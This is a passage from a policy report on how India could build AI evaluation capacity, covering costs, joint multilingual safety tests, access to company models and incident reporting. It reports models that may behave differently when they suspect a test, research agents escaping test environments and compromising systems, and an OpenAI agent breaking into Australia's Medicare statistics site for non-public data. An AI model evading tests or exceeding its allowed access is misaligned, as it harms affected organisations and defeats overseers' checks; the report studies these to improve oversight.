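This is about 3 percent of the yearly cost of the 30-person institute on civil-service pay. Using models that reason at length would multiply the fees several times. If the work needs doctors at four times the hourly rate, the translation and checking alone would cost ₹1.6 crore. Organising the reviewers is a bigger problem than the cost, because two for each of 22 languages makes 44 people, and finding two who can judge medical answers in Santali will take much longer than running the models.

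Asking more questions also can't correct a bad machine judge. If the machine wrongly fails 10 percent of good answers in Santali and none in Hindi, the results will show a false gap between the languages, whether the institute asks 1,000 questions or 100,000. People therefore need to check a sample of the machine's grades in every language, and the institute should check more answers where the machine does badly. Checking 10 percent of the answers by hand gives about 109 per language. If the human checkers agree with the machine on 90 percent of those, the margin of error on that figure is about 6 percentage points.

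Any questions the institute publishes may also end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the test. ISED thinks that evaluators can reduce this risk substantially only by withholding a large part of each test set, and that independent bodies such as the Network's members are well suited to keeping the hidden questions. *Inspect India Evals* published its datasets, which was good for openness but means a future institute will need a second, private set.

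### What remains hard

#### Agents

Agents are AI systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, such as booking a journey or repairing software. The Network left them out of its first guide because testing them raises extra problems, including how to build the sandbox and how to judge a long series of actions. Inspect can run tests of agents, so software is a smaller obstacle than cost.

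The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to an article reposted by traeai. Running one benchmark once on a frontier model can cost $2,829. The 30-person institute's yearly budget for model access, about $250,000, would pay for six projects of that size and nothing else.

Tests that use little computing power can also give the wrong answer. In July 2026 the British institute warned that developers and policymakers may underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks if they test it with too little computing power (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A successful break-in during such a test is good evidence of danger, but if the attack fails, a small institute can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or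 needed more computing.

#### Dangerous biology and cyber-attacks

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by December 2025 models already outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They had also begun to complete cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. A useful test therefore needs questions that challenge a very good specialist, and other specialists to answer them for a human comparison score, but few of these people are looking for jobs in a new government office.

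A good test of weapons knowledge is dangerous because its questions contain some of that knowledge. ISED advises against publishing such datasets and would share them only with vetted recipients who need them. A small institute would need secure rooms, isolated computers and security clearances before it could accept a copy.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to build an evaluation: within government, with a contractor, through grants to outsiders, or by an AI company. The grant model suits India's cells and is fine for language and bias tests that anyone may see. For biology and weapons tests, the government would do better to use its own defence and public health laboratories, with the institute supplying knowledge of AI models. The institute could also start testing through joint exercises with other governments.

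#### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. An evaluator can report when a model's output mentions a possible test, but the Network warns that a model may recognise a test without any sign of this in its output, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, but a small institute can avoid part of this problem by choosing what it tests. A model that doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can't produce it just because it suspects a test. Tests of whether a model will help with fraud are more vulnerable, since a model could refuse only when it thinks someone is checking. Real helpline messages, used with the department's permission and with personal details removed, would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than questions written for the test.

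#### Models that the public can't download or use

A small institute can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its test questions private and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same version. When it uses a company's model over the internet, the company receives the questions and may keep them, which could spoil a private test set after one use. The institute should therefore ask for written terms on data storage. The company can also change the model without warning, so the institute should regularly repeat a short set of questions to check whether the results have changed.

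A small institute can do neither kind of test on a model that is unreleased, or released only to chosen customers, unless the company gives it access. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model was one example. An Indian institute would need the company's permission to test such a model however good its engineers are.

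## What have partnerships between governments delivered?

Partnerships between governments have mostly delivered shared test methods and software. They have also led to three joint testing exercises, and the UK and the US have jointly evaluated models before companies released them. A country that joins a partnership can expect help with its own tests, but it probably won't get access to unreleased models through its partners.

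### The first two-country agreements

In a memorandum of understanding signed in April 2024, the UK and the US promised to work towards a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. The memorandum is a statement of intent, so neither government can enforce it.

The two institutes did more than the minimum. By the end of 2024, they had jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published findings on each model's abilities in biology, cyber-attacks and software development. But the two companies had given them access to the models, and the memorandum only made it easier for the institutes to share the work. A third country that signed the same text would still have needed the companies' permission.

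Even a close partner can lose that access. In September 2026, the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the British institute, and the institute lost access for 17 days despite the memorandum.

The UK made a similar agreement with Canada in May 2024, covering shared expertise in testing, staff exchanges and computing. Canada launched its institute only in November that year, so at first there was little to exchange. The clearest result so far is joint funding, with Canada's institute helping to fund the Alignment Project, the British research grant programme.

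Staff exchanges are harder to trace under either agreement, though an exchange may be worth more to a new institute than a joint report. An engineer who spends six months running tests in London learns which shortcuts invalidate a result and can teach that to colleagues at home. Governments probably find exchanges easier to promise than to arrange because the host has to find a desk, a supervisor and work that doesn't require security clearance.

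### The International Network since 2024

By mid-2024, several pairs of governments were talking separately about the same tests. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to bring the AI safety institutes together. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the network's founding text, the Seoul Statement. The signatories wanted to speed up the science of AI safety and make their institutes' work compatible. They listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations, but did not set specific goals or decide how the network would work.

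CSIS urged the members to settle both questions early, because cooperation takes staff time and possibly money. It also noted that the same small group of qualified officials already had to attend AI meetings of the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and ISO. This is a bigger problem for a team of twelve than for the British institute, which could send someone to every meeting with little effect on its other work.

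Technical experts from the Network's ten members met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. A year later they met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also suited members that were dropping the word at home, as the British and American institutes already had.

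The San Diego meeting produced eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are sound but unsurprising, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before starting it and including estimates of uncertainty. More importantly for India and Kenya, members agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently across them. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

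In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, on automated evaluation. That was 20 months after the San Francisco meeting, a long time in a field where models change every few months. But ten governments back the guide, so a new institute can adopt it without defending every choice itself. Members plan to agree on further guidance, particularly on AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute.

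### Why Kenya belongs and India doesn't

The Network's public announcements name its members but don't describe an admission procedure. The founding list suggests that governments settled membership through diplomacy. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but in September 2024 Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. CSIS doesn't explain the choice. Kenya's president had made a state visit to Washington that May, and the US may also have wanted an African member in a group of rich countries.

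At the Seoul summit, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in supporting a ministerial statement on AI safety, which Tech Policy Press describes as reaffirming the importance of a collaborative approach. The Network grew out of a separate text, the Seoul Statement, which was signed by a smaller group that did not include India.

Neither India nor the Network seems to have publicly explained India's absence. One possible reason is that India had no institute when the Network began and did not announce one until two months after the San Francisco meeting. Having an institute can't have been a strict requirement, because Kenya joined without one. The lack of one may matter more now, since members translate test questions, check answers and write guidance, and the Indian government has not yet formally set up a body that could do this work.

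India might also prefer to discuss AI elsewhere. Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister who spoke in Geneva in July 2026, said that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the United Nations, Prokerala reported. India also stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai and which has 29 participating countries. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, warns that staying out of such groups could leave India isolated. But India has joined other small groups when it saw a benefit, including an American-led one on supply chains, so a general dislike of small groups doesn't explain much.

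The most likely explanation is therefore that India did not sign the founding text and has not since built an institute that would give it an obvious reason to ask to join.

India is not known to be an observer either. Published accounts of the Network's San Diego and Seoul meetings mention companies, researchers and civil society groups but no observer governments. The Network planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which would have given Indian officials a chance to talk to its members, but hosting a meeting would not by itself give India a regular seat.

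### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint testing exercise before the San Francisco meeting. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given, and on its abilities in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept". The aim was to learn how institutes could run the same test and get comparable results.

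A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests on cybersecurity.

The second exercise is the most useful to India. It tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can grade the answers reliably. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the writing of the first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists participants from every member of the Network except the United States.

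The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight models, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes used only part of the set for some languages, including Cantonese.

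The work went in stages:

1. Institutes translated the prompts, often by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.
2. Singapore's institute put them to both models using its Moonshot software.
3. A third language model graded each answer on whether it was acceptable and whether the tested model had refused.
4. Human annotators graded the same answers and wrote down why they disagreed with the machine.

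If the two grades differed, the human one counted. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally somewhat worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percent. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of those prompts.

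English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored about 8 percent below the highest-scoring language for one model and about 14 percent below for the other. A common fault was to warn the user and then help anyway. For example, one model explained that finding someone's home address from their internet address could be illegal, then outlined how to do it "for educational purposes".

That fault also explains most of the disagreements between the human and machine graders. The machine often passed an answer because it contained a warning, when a person who read to the end would have failed it. The rate of disagreement varied greatly by language.

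| Language | Answers on which human and machine grades differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

An evaluator who relied on the machine would therefore tend to overstate the models' safety, and by more in Telugu than in Malay.

Most of the exercise's results come from a single run, although Singapore's institute repeated the English test three times and the Japanese one twice and found the results consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 27B, but the open-weight Mistral Large of that period had 123 billion. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to the models people use today, but the findings about grading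 and translation should stay useful for longer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, cites the exercise in an issue brief and singles out the large grading gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

### An Indian language, tested from Canada

Canada's institute handled Telugu, the only language in the exercise spoken mainly in India. One native speaker corrected the machine translations and graded the answers, and no one else checked the work.

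Japanese researchers wrote some of the prompts, other people translated those into English, and Canada's institute then translated the English into Telugu. Any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. One prompt asked for the mock exam results of a pupil at a Japanese high school. This tests whether a model protects privacy, but a Telugu speaker in Hyderabad is more likely to ask about a neighbour's ration card or a cousin's medical records.

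The models did so badly that their scores are hard to interpret. One answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English. Both sometimes mixed the two languages, and the Canadian team found stray words in other scripts, including Cyrillic. Some answers were so muddled that the annotator could mark them safe, because nobody could have used them to do harm. The team questioned whether such answers were safe. A villager who asks about a medicine may still act on an answer that reads fluently but makes no sense.

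The institutes had defined an acceptable answer as both relevant and safe, and during the exercise they added a "not applicable" label for odd cases. Even so, the Canadian team reports that much of the output it marked harmless was unrelated to the question. The team suggests that the models should have answered most of the Telugu prompts with "I don't understand the language", which they almost never did.

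India could run a better test for roughly ₹204,000, or $2,400. This assumes that translating all 699 prompts into Telugu takes 15 minutes each and that two people each spend five minutes on every answer from two models, for a total of about 410 hours at ₹500 an hour. Writing new prompts about Indian situations would take longer, but Singapore's institute has published the datasets and scoring methods through Moonshot, so India could start from those without being a member of the Network.

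Australia's part in the exercise is a useful example. The country did not yet have an AI safety institute, so it drew on researchers from five organisations, including the national science agency's data group, a university and a private security laboratory, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia also repeated the Mandarin test independently to see whether running the models on a different computing set-up changed the results. India's planned cells could do the same kind of work under a small central office.

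### What institutes can tell each other

Joint tests require sharing information, some of which is dangerous or belongs to a company. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the Network. For anything that would be useful to share, they would ask whether it could contain a company's confidential information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security.

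If the answer to both questions is no, they should share it by default. If either is clearly yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with one trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
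| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Companies' confidential model information |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr reasons from the interests of the UK and the US. When she wrote, neither country's institute could force a company to hand over a model, so after a leak they could lose the cooperation they depended on. But sharing also helps them, because foreign institutes can take on part of the work and companies face fewer conflicting demands.

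The first column is encouraging for a new member but less valuable than it looks, because much of it is already public. Anyone can download Inspect, the British testing software, or read the Network's guide. Membership adds early drafts, informal advice about what went wrong and a chance to influence the next test. The third column lists what a country without frontier companies would most want, but Thurnherr would keep all of it out of the Network. To get any of it, India will have to negotiate with a particular government or company.

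She also warns that too much sharing could create a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same methods. The Telugu prompts are a small example of this danger. If ten institutes adopt the same flawed translation, their results will agree but be wrong.

In July 2026 Canada's institute addressed the same problem from the evaluator's side. It argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and how they ran it, while using what it calls selective disclosure to withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks.

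The two proposals are fairly compatible. Suppose an Indian institute discovers that a certain phrasing in Hindi gets a model to help forge identity documents. It could publish the purpose of the test, the number of attempts and the success rate. It would give the exact wording only to the model's developer, which could then fix the problem, and perhaps to another institute that agreed to keep it secret and repeat the test. Readers could then judge the finding without learning how to reproduce it.

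India would need to earn that kind of trust from others. A written policy on who can see sensitive material, and a record of following it, would help an institute more than another general declaration.

### India's own agreements

India has agreements that touch on AI with most of the governments it would want as testing partners. These agreements deal mainly with infrastructure, research and business. Safety is usually a minor part.

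| Partner | Main agreements | Relevance to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Technology Security Initiative, July 2024; joint AI centre announced October 2025 | A possible route to work with the British institute |
| US | TRUST technology initiative, February 2025; San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Mostly infrastructure, supply chains and protection of technology |
| EU | Trade and Technology Council, February 2025 meeting | Promises cooperation between the EU AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission on trustworthy AI |
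| Japan | AI cooperation initiative, August 2025 | Broad cooperation on AI, including language models |
| Singapore | Memorandum on digital technologies, September 2024 | Includes AI and cybersecurity |

None of these partnerships appears to have led to a published joint evaluation of an AI model. One obvious reason is that India has no working AI safety institute. For the EU's AI Office to cooperate with India as promised, for example, it needs a team there that can run a test or comment on a method.

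The most recent agreement is the San Francisco Declaration, which India signed with nine other countries on 15 November 2026. The signatories want to cooperate more closely to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They plan working groups on supply chains, innovation and protecting critical technologies from unauthorised access and misuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that India had joined earlier.

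Six of the other nine signatories (the US, the UK, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) also belong to the International Network, so Indian officials will already be meeting most of the governments they would need to persuade if India applied to join the Network. The working group on misuse could also give India a reason to propose joint tests. But a pact about securing chips and infrastructure can run for years without anyone testing a model, and the officials involved will probably come from trade and foreign ministries.

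Singapore looks like the best partner for a first joint test. It has led multilingual work, its software is free, and its institute has coordinated countries with very different capacities. It also has a practical interest, since Tamil is one of its four official languages and was missing from the multilingual exercise.

### The US–China channel

In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and China said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought these steps towards cooperation were important.

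The US and Chinese governments made the commitment in separate statements. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and the Chinese government promised one for "AI incidents". That difference is probably harmless, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

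In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described more ambitious plans. The US and China would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel for alerts or what would happen after one was sent.

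The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to major military actions. The second version is much narrower, because armed forces make thousands of small decisions for every major operation.

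Shrivastava, of the IndiaAI Mission, objected in October that India and other countries must help make AI safety rules. This is slightly overstated as a criticism of the September agreement, because a crisis channel between two rivals doesn't make rules for anyone else, and adding members could make it slower and less frank.

His concern applies more strongly to the talks on testing methods. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the frontier models that India uses. If their governments agree on a way to test for dangerous abilities, companies will have good reason to optimise for it and little reason to run a separate Indian test. India would then inherit a method designed without its languages or public services in mind.

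India would also benefit from receiving the alerts. The agreement commits the United States to a channel with China but not with India, even if an American model used by Indian banks starts attacking other computers. India could ask both governments to pass on warnings about models that Indians use. This would be easier to grant than a seat at the talks, and an Indian institute would give them a point of contact. A shared definition of an AI incident would also help, and Thurnherr lists such definitions among the things institutes can safely share.

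### Do junior partners only carry out others' agendas?

The suspicion is reasonable. CSIS openly says that one reason for the US to support the Network is to extend American leadership in AI governance. It hoped that joining the Network alongside the EU AI Office would help the US influence European rules for frontier models, most of which American companies build. The US also announced which country would be the last founding member.

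The multilingual exercise had a similar division of labour. Singapore's institute ran the main tests, wrote the guide for annotators and analysed the results. Other members translated prompts, graded answers and wrote about their languages. Of the three sets of prompts, one was Japanese, one came from Meta and one came from MLCommons, an industry-backed consortium in the US, so none came from Kenya.

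Kenya did get something from taking part, a test of two models in Kiswahili, one of the ten languages covered. The models differed by up to 31 percentage points in how often they gave acceptable answers in it. This would be one of the most useful results in the report for a Kenyan ministry choosing a model, but the ministry can't use it because Vij and colleagues call the models A and B without identifying them. Anonymity probably made the exercise easier to agree on, and the report was mainly about methods, but it disadvantaged the countries with the fewest other tests to consult.

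Singapore is the best evidence that countries without Britain's staff or America's companies can set part of the agenda if they bring people and a proposal. It has no frontier laboratory and fewer people than many Indian cities, yet it led the exercise that mattered most to countries outside the English-speaking world. Japan supplied a dataset, and its questions became part of the test everyone used. In July 2026, Singapore, Canada and France wrote the answers to the Network's open questions.

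Staying outside doesn't protect a country from other people's agendas either. The Network tested Telugu in its multilingual exercise without India, using Japanese questions and one Telugu speaker in Canada. As a member, India might have had to spend a few hundred hours on a test it had not designed, but it could also have insisted on a second annotator and questions about ration cards, and asked which models were being tested.

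## What can a country get from AI companies, and at what cost?

AI companies readily offer governments training, credits and investment. Very few governments get to test a model before its release, and there is no public record of a middle-income country doing so. A middle-income country is more likely to get prompt warnings about incidents and fuller access to models already on sale, but it needs to ask for these in writing.

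### Five levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the product treats an ordinary user at the time of the test | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Research credits | The same, from a larger sample | The same |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model is able to do, even if the public product would refuse | Whether the safeguards on the public product work |
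| Pre-release access | Whether the model has dangerous abilities, while the company can still change or delay it | How the company uses the model internally |
| A view of internal operations and incident records | Whether the company's own monitoring and controls work, and what has already gone wrong | Whatever the company keeps outside the agreed scope |

An institute with an ordinary account has to test on the company's terms. Stanford HAI, a university institute that reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, points out that a company can restrict the accounts researchers need and block some of their requests. An Indian tester who spends a week trying to get a model to forge identity papers in Hindi looks much like a criminal to the company, and could lose the account halfway through. A written exemption for the institute would prevent this and would require very little of the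 company.

Research credits let researchers use a model for free up to a set value. Testers can use them to ask the model more questions, which reduces the margin of error, but the model and its filters stay the same. Companies also give credits and similar support for work unrelated to testing. For example, when Anthropic signed an agreement with Australia in 2026, it announced A$3 million in partnerships with research institutions. The institutions would use its Claude models to improve medical diagnosis and treatment and to support computer science education.

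If a model refuses to plan an attack on a power grid, the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to do it or its safeguards are blocking it. Testing a version without safeguards helps to tell which. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US centre, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

If a model is tested before release, the company can still fix it or hold it back. But outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, says that even the US centre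 lacks the time and access it needs for rigorous tests. A government with less influence over the companies should expect less time and access than the US centre gets.

Some evaluators also want white-box access, which lets them study a model's internal workings. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that this can show whether a model does the right thing for the right reason, which would help with models that behave better when they recognise a test. Companies worry that an outsider could steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Apollo suggests software that lets evaluators analyse a model without being able to copy it. Open-weight models don't carry this risk because their weights are already public.

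The highest level of access covers what the company does with models it has not released. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz's editorial in *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

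In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by the British research organisation GovAI, recommends that these evaluators first examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended.

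A small institute would struggle to take up this offer. Sending two people to California for a year would take up a quarter of a twelve-person institute's technical staff. The institute could instead ask each company for the full reports of the embedded evaluators the company already hosts.

### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that this new access leads to useful results, which it often might not. Suppose a company gives an Indian institute access to an unreleased model for two days. The institute asks 50 questions about dangerous chemistry, gets no harmful answers and reports this. A test this small can't rule out occasional harmful answers, and the company may change the model again before release. The company can still announce that the Indian government has tested its model.

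Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the September commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators start from a specific safety claim by the developer and try to verify or disprove it. For example, an evaluator with access to the records can check a claim that monitoring covers every internal agent, but the claim "our model is safe" is too vague to check.

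GovAI wants continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Apollo has an interest in these proposals because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but strict conditions would limit its freedom too.

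Much of this advice also suits a two-day test. Before receiving the model, the institute can write down the claim it will test and the result that would contradict it. After the test, it can ask the company to confirm in writing whether the released version is the one the institute tested.

### How the American and British arrangements have changed

The US institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Within months, it and the British institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The US centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

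The agreements now serve purposes besides safety. NIST says they support testing in classified settings and help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Other governments should therefore expect the US to keep some results to itself, even if it shares test methods.

The British institute's access has always been voluntary, and it depends on the US government as well as on the companies. The institute has still obtained more access than most foreign bodies. In May 2026, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri 2026) described it as the only non-American organisation with access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The institute concluded that Mythos could exploit such flaws on its own, in tasks that would take professionals days.

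### What companies have agreed with other governments

Anthropic and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). One clause provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with official safety bodies, and another mentions safety research with universities. Most of the rest is about economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups, skills and the use of AI in the public service. The memorandum has no legal effect, gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, and leaves Australia free to make similar agreements with other companies.

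In its announcement of the memorandum, Anthropic says it will share its findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint evaluations. The memorandum itself doesn't mention evaluations or pre-release access, so Australia would have trouble holding the company to what it announced. Capital Brief reports that Anthropic has similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

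India's arrangements with AI companies are mostly about using and selling AI. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme with Indian partners, beginning with the Tata Group, to build computing infrastructure, increase businesses' use of AI and train workers. Google DeepMind announced a partnership with government agencies on AI for science and education, according to Axios (2026). Chaudhuri puts Microsoft's and Google's combined investment in India at more than $30 billion over eight months.

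The Decoder reports that Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and supports a WhatsApp helpline for India's courts, which have 50 million pending cases. Anthropic has also been collecting better training data in ten Indian languages. This is the part of its Indian work most relevant to safety, because a model that understands Tamil better should make fewer dangerous mistakes in it. An independent test would be needed to show how much the model has improved.

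None of these programmes is known to let the Indian government test a model for safety, before or after release. The closest arrangement is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which Indian and foreign companies made at the summit. The companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. If this information showed that many Indians ask chatbots about medicines, an institute would know to test those answers first. But the commitments let companies choose how they evaluate their models, so their results may not be comparable.

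### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

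| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learning of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company then reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials first saw the email about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. There was no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI apologised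 on 28 September and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have responded better.

Better notification terms would have removed much of the delay. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by 26 days, to about 15 August. A named contact who understood AI incidents could have saved most of the last nine days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened that period, which is a good reason for embedded evaluators to start with monitoring.

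The wording of such a duty also matters. A duty to report faults in products sold in Australia would not have covered the agent, because it was a research tool. Anthropic's memorandum with Australia contains no duty to report incidents, so an identical agreement with OpenAI would have made no difference.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found a weakness in the government's own procedures, which work well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one.

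OpenAI doesn't seem to oppose such a duty. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. By November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

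India already requires companies to report cyber incidents that involve AI agents. It is less clear how this requirement would apply if a foreign company's research agent, during training, got into an Indian server it was not meant to access, with no Indian customer involved. India could settle this in its agreements with AI companies without waiting for its AI law.

### What India can bargain with

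India has many users and customers that AI companies want. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February 2026. India is also Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026).

In a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) urge India to use its market leverage to negotiate "reciprocity and compliance" from foreign AI providers. They propose requiring a national security impact report for every model, including imported ones. In the foreword, the diplomat Pankaj Saran argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour because it provides so many customers and so much talent and data. Chaudhuri expects the government to make market access harder for companies that are expanding in India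 if Indians can't use their best models.

A large number of users gives a country less bargaining power if most of them pay little. OpenAI offered Indians a subscription for under $5 and later made it free for a year. The company presumably hopes they will pay eventually, so losing them would hurt it, but blocking ChatGPT would also hurt the Indian students and businesses that rely on it. The government can put pressure on companies through public contracts with much less damage. For example, it could open its planned list of approved bidders for government AI projects only to companies that accept a duty to report incidents.

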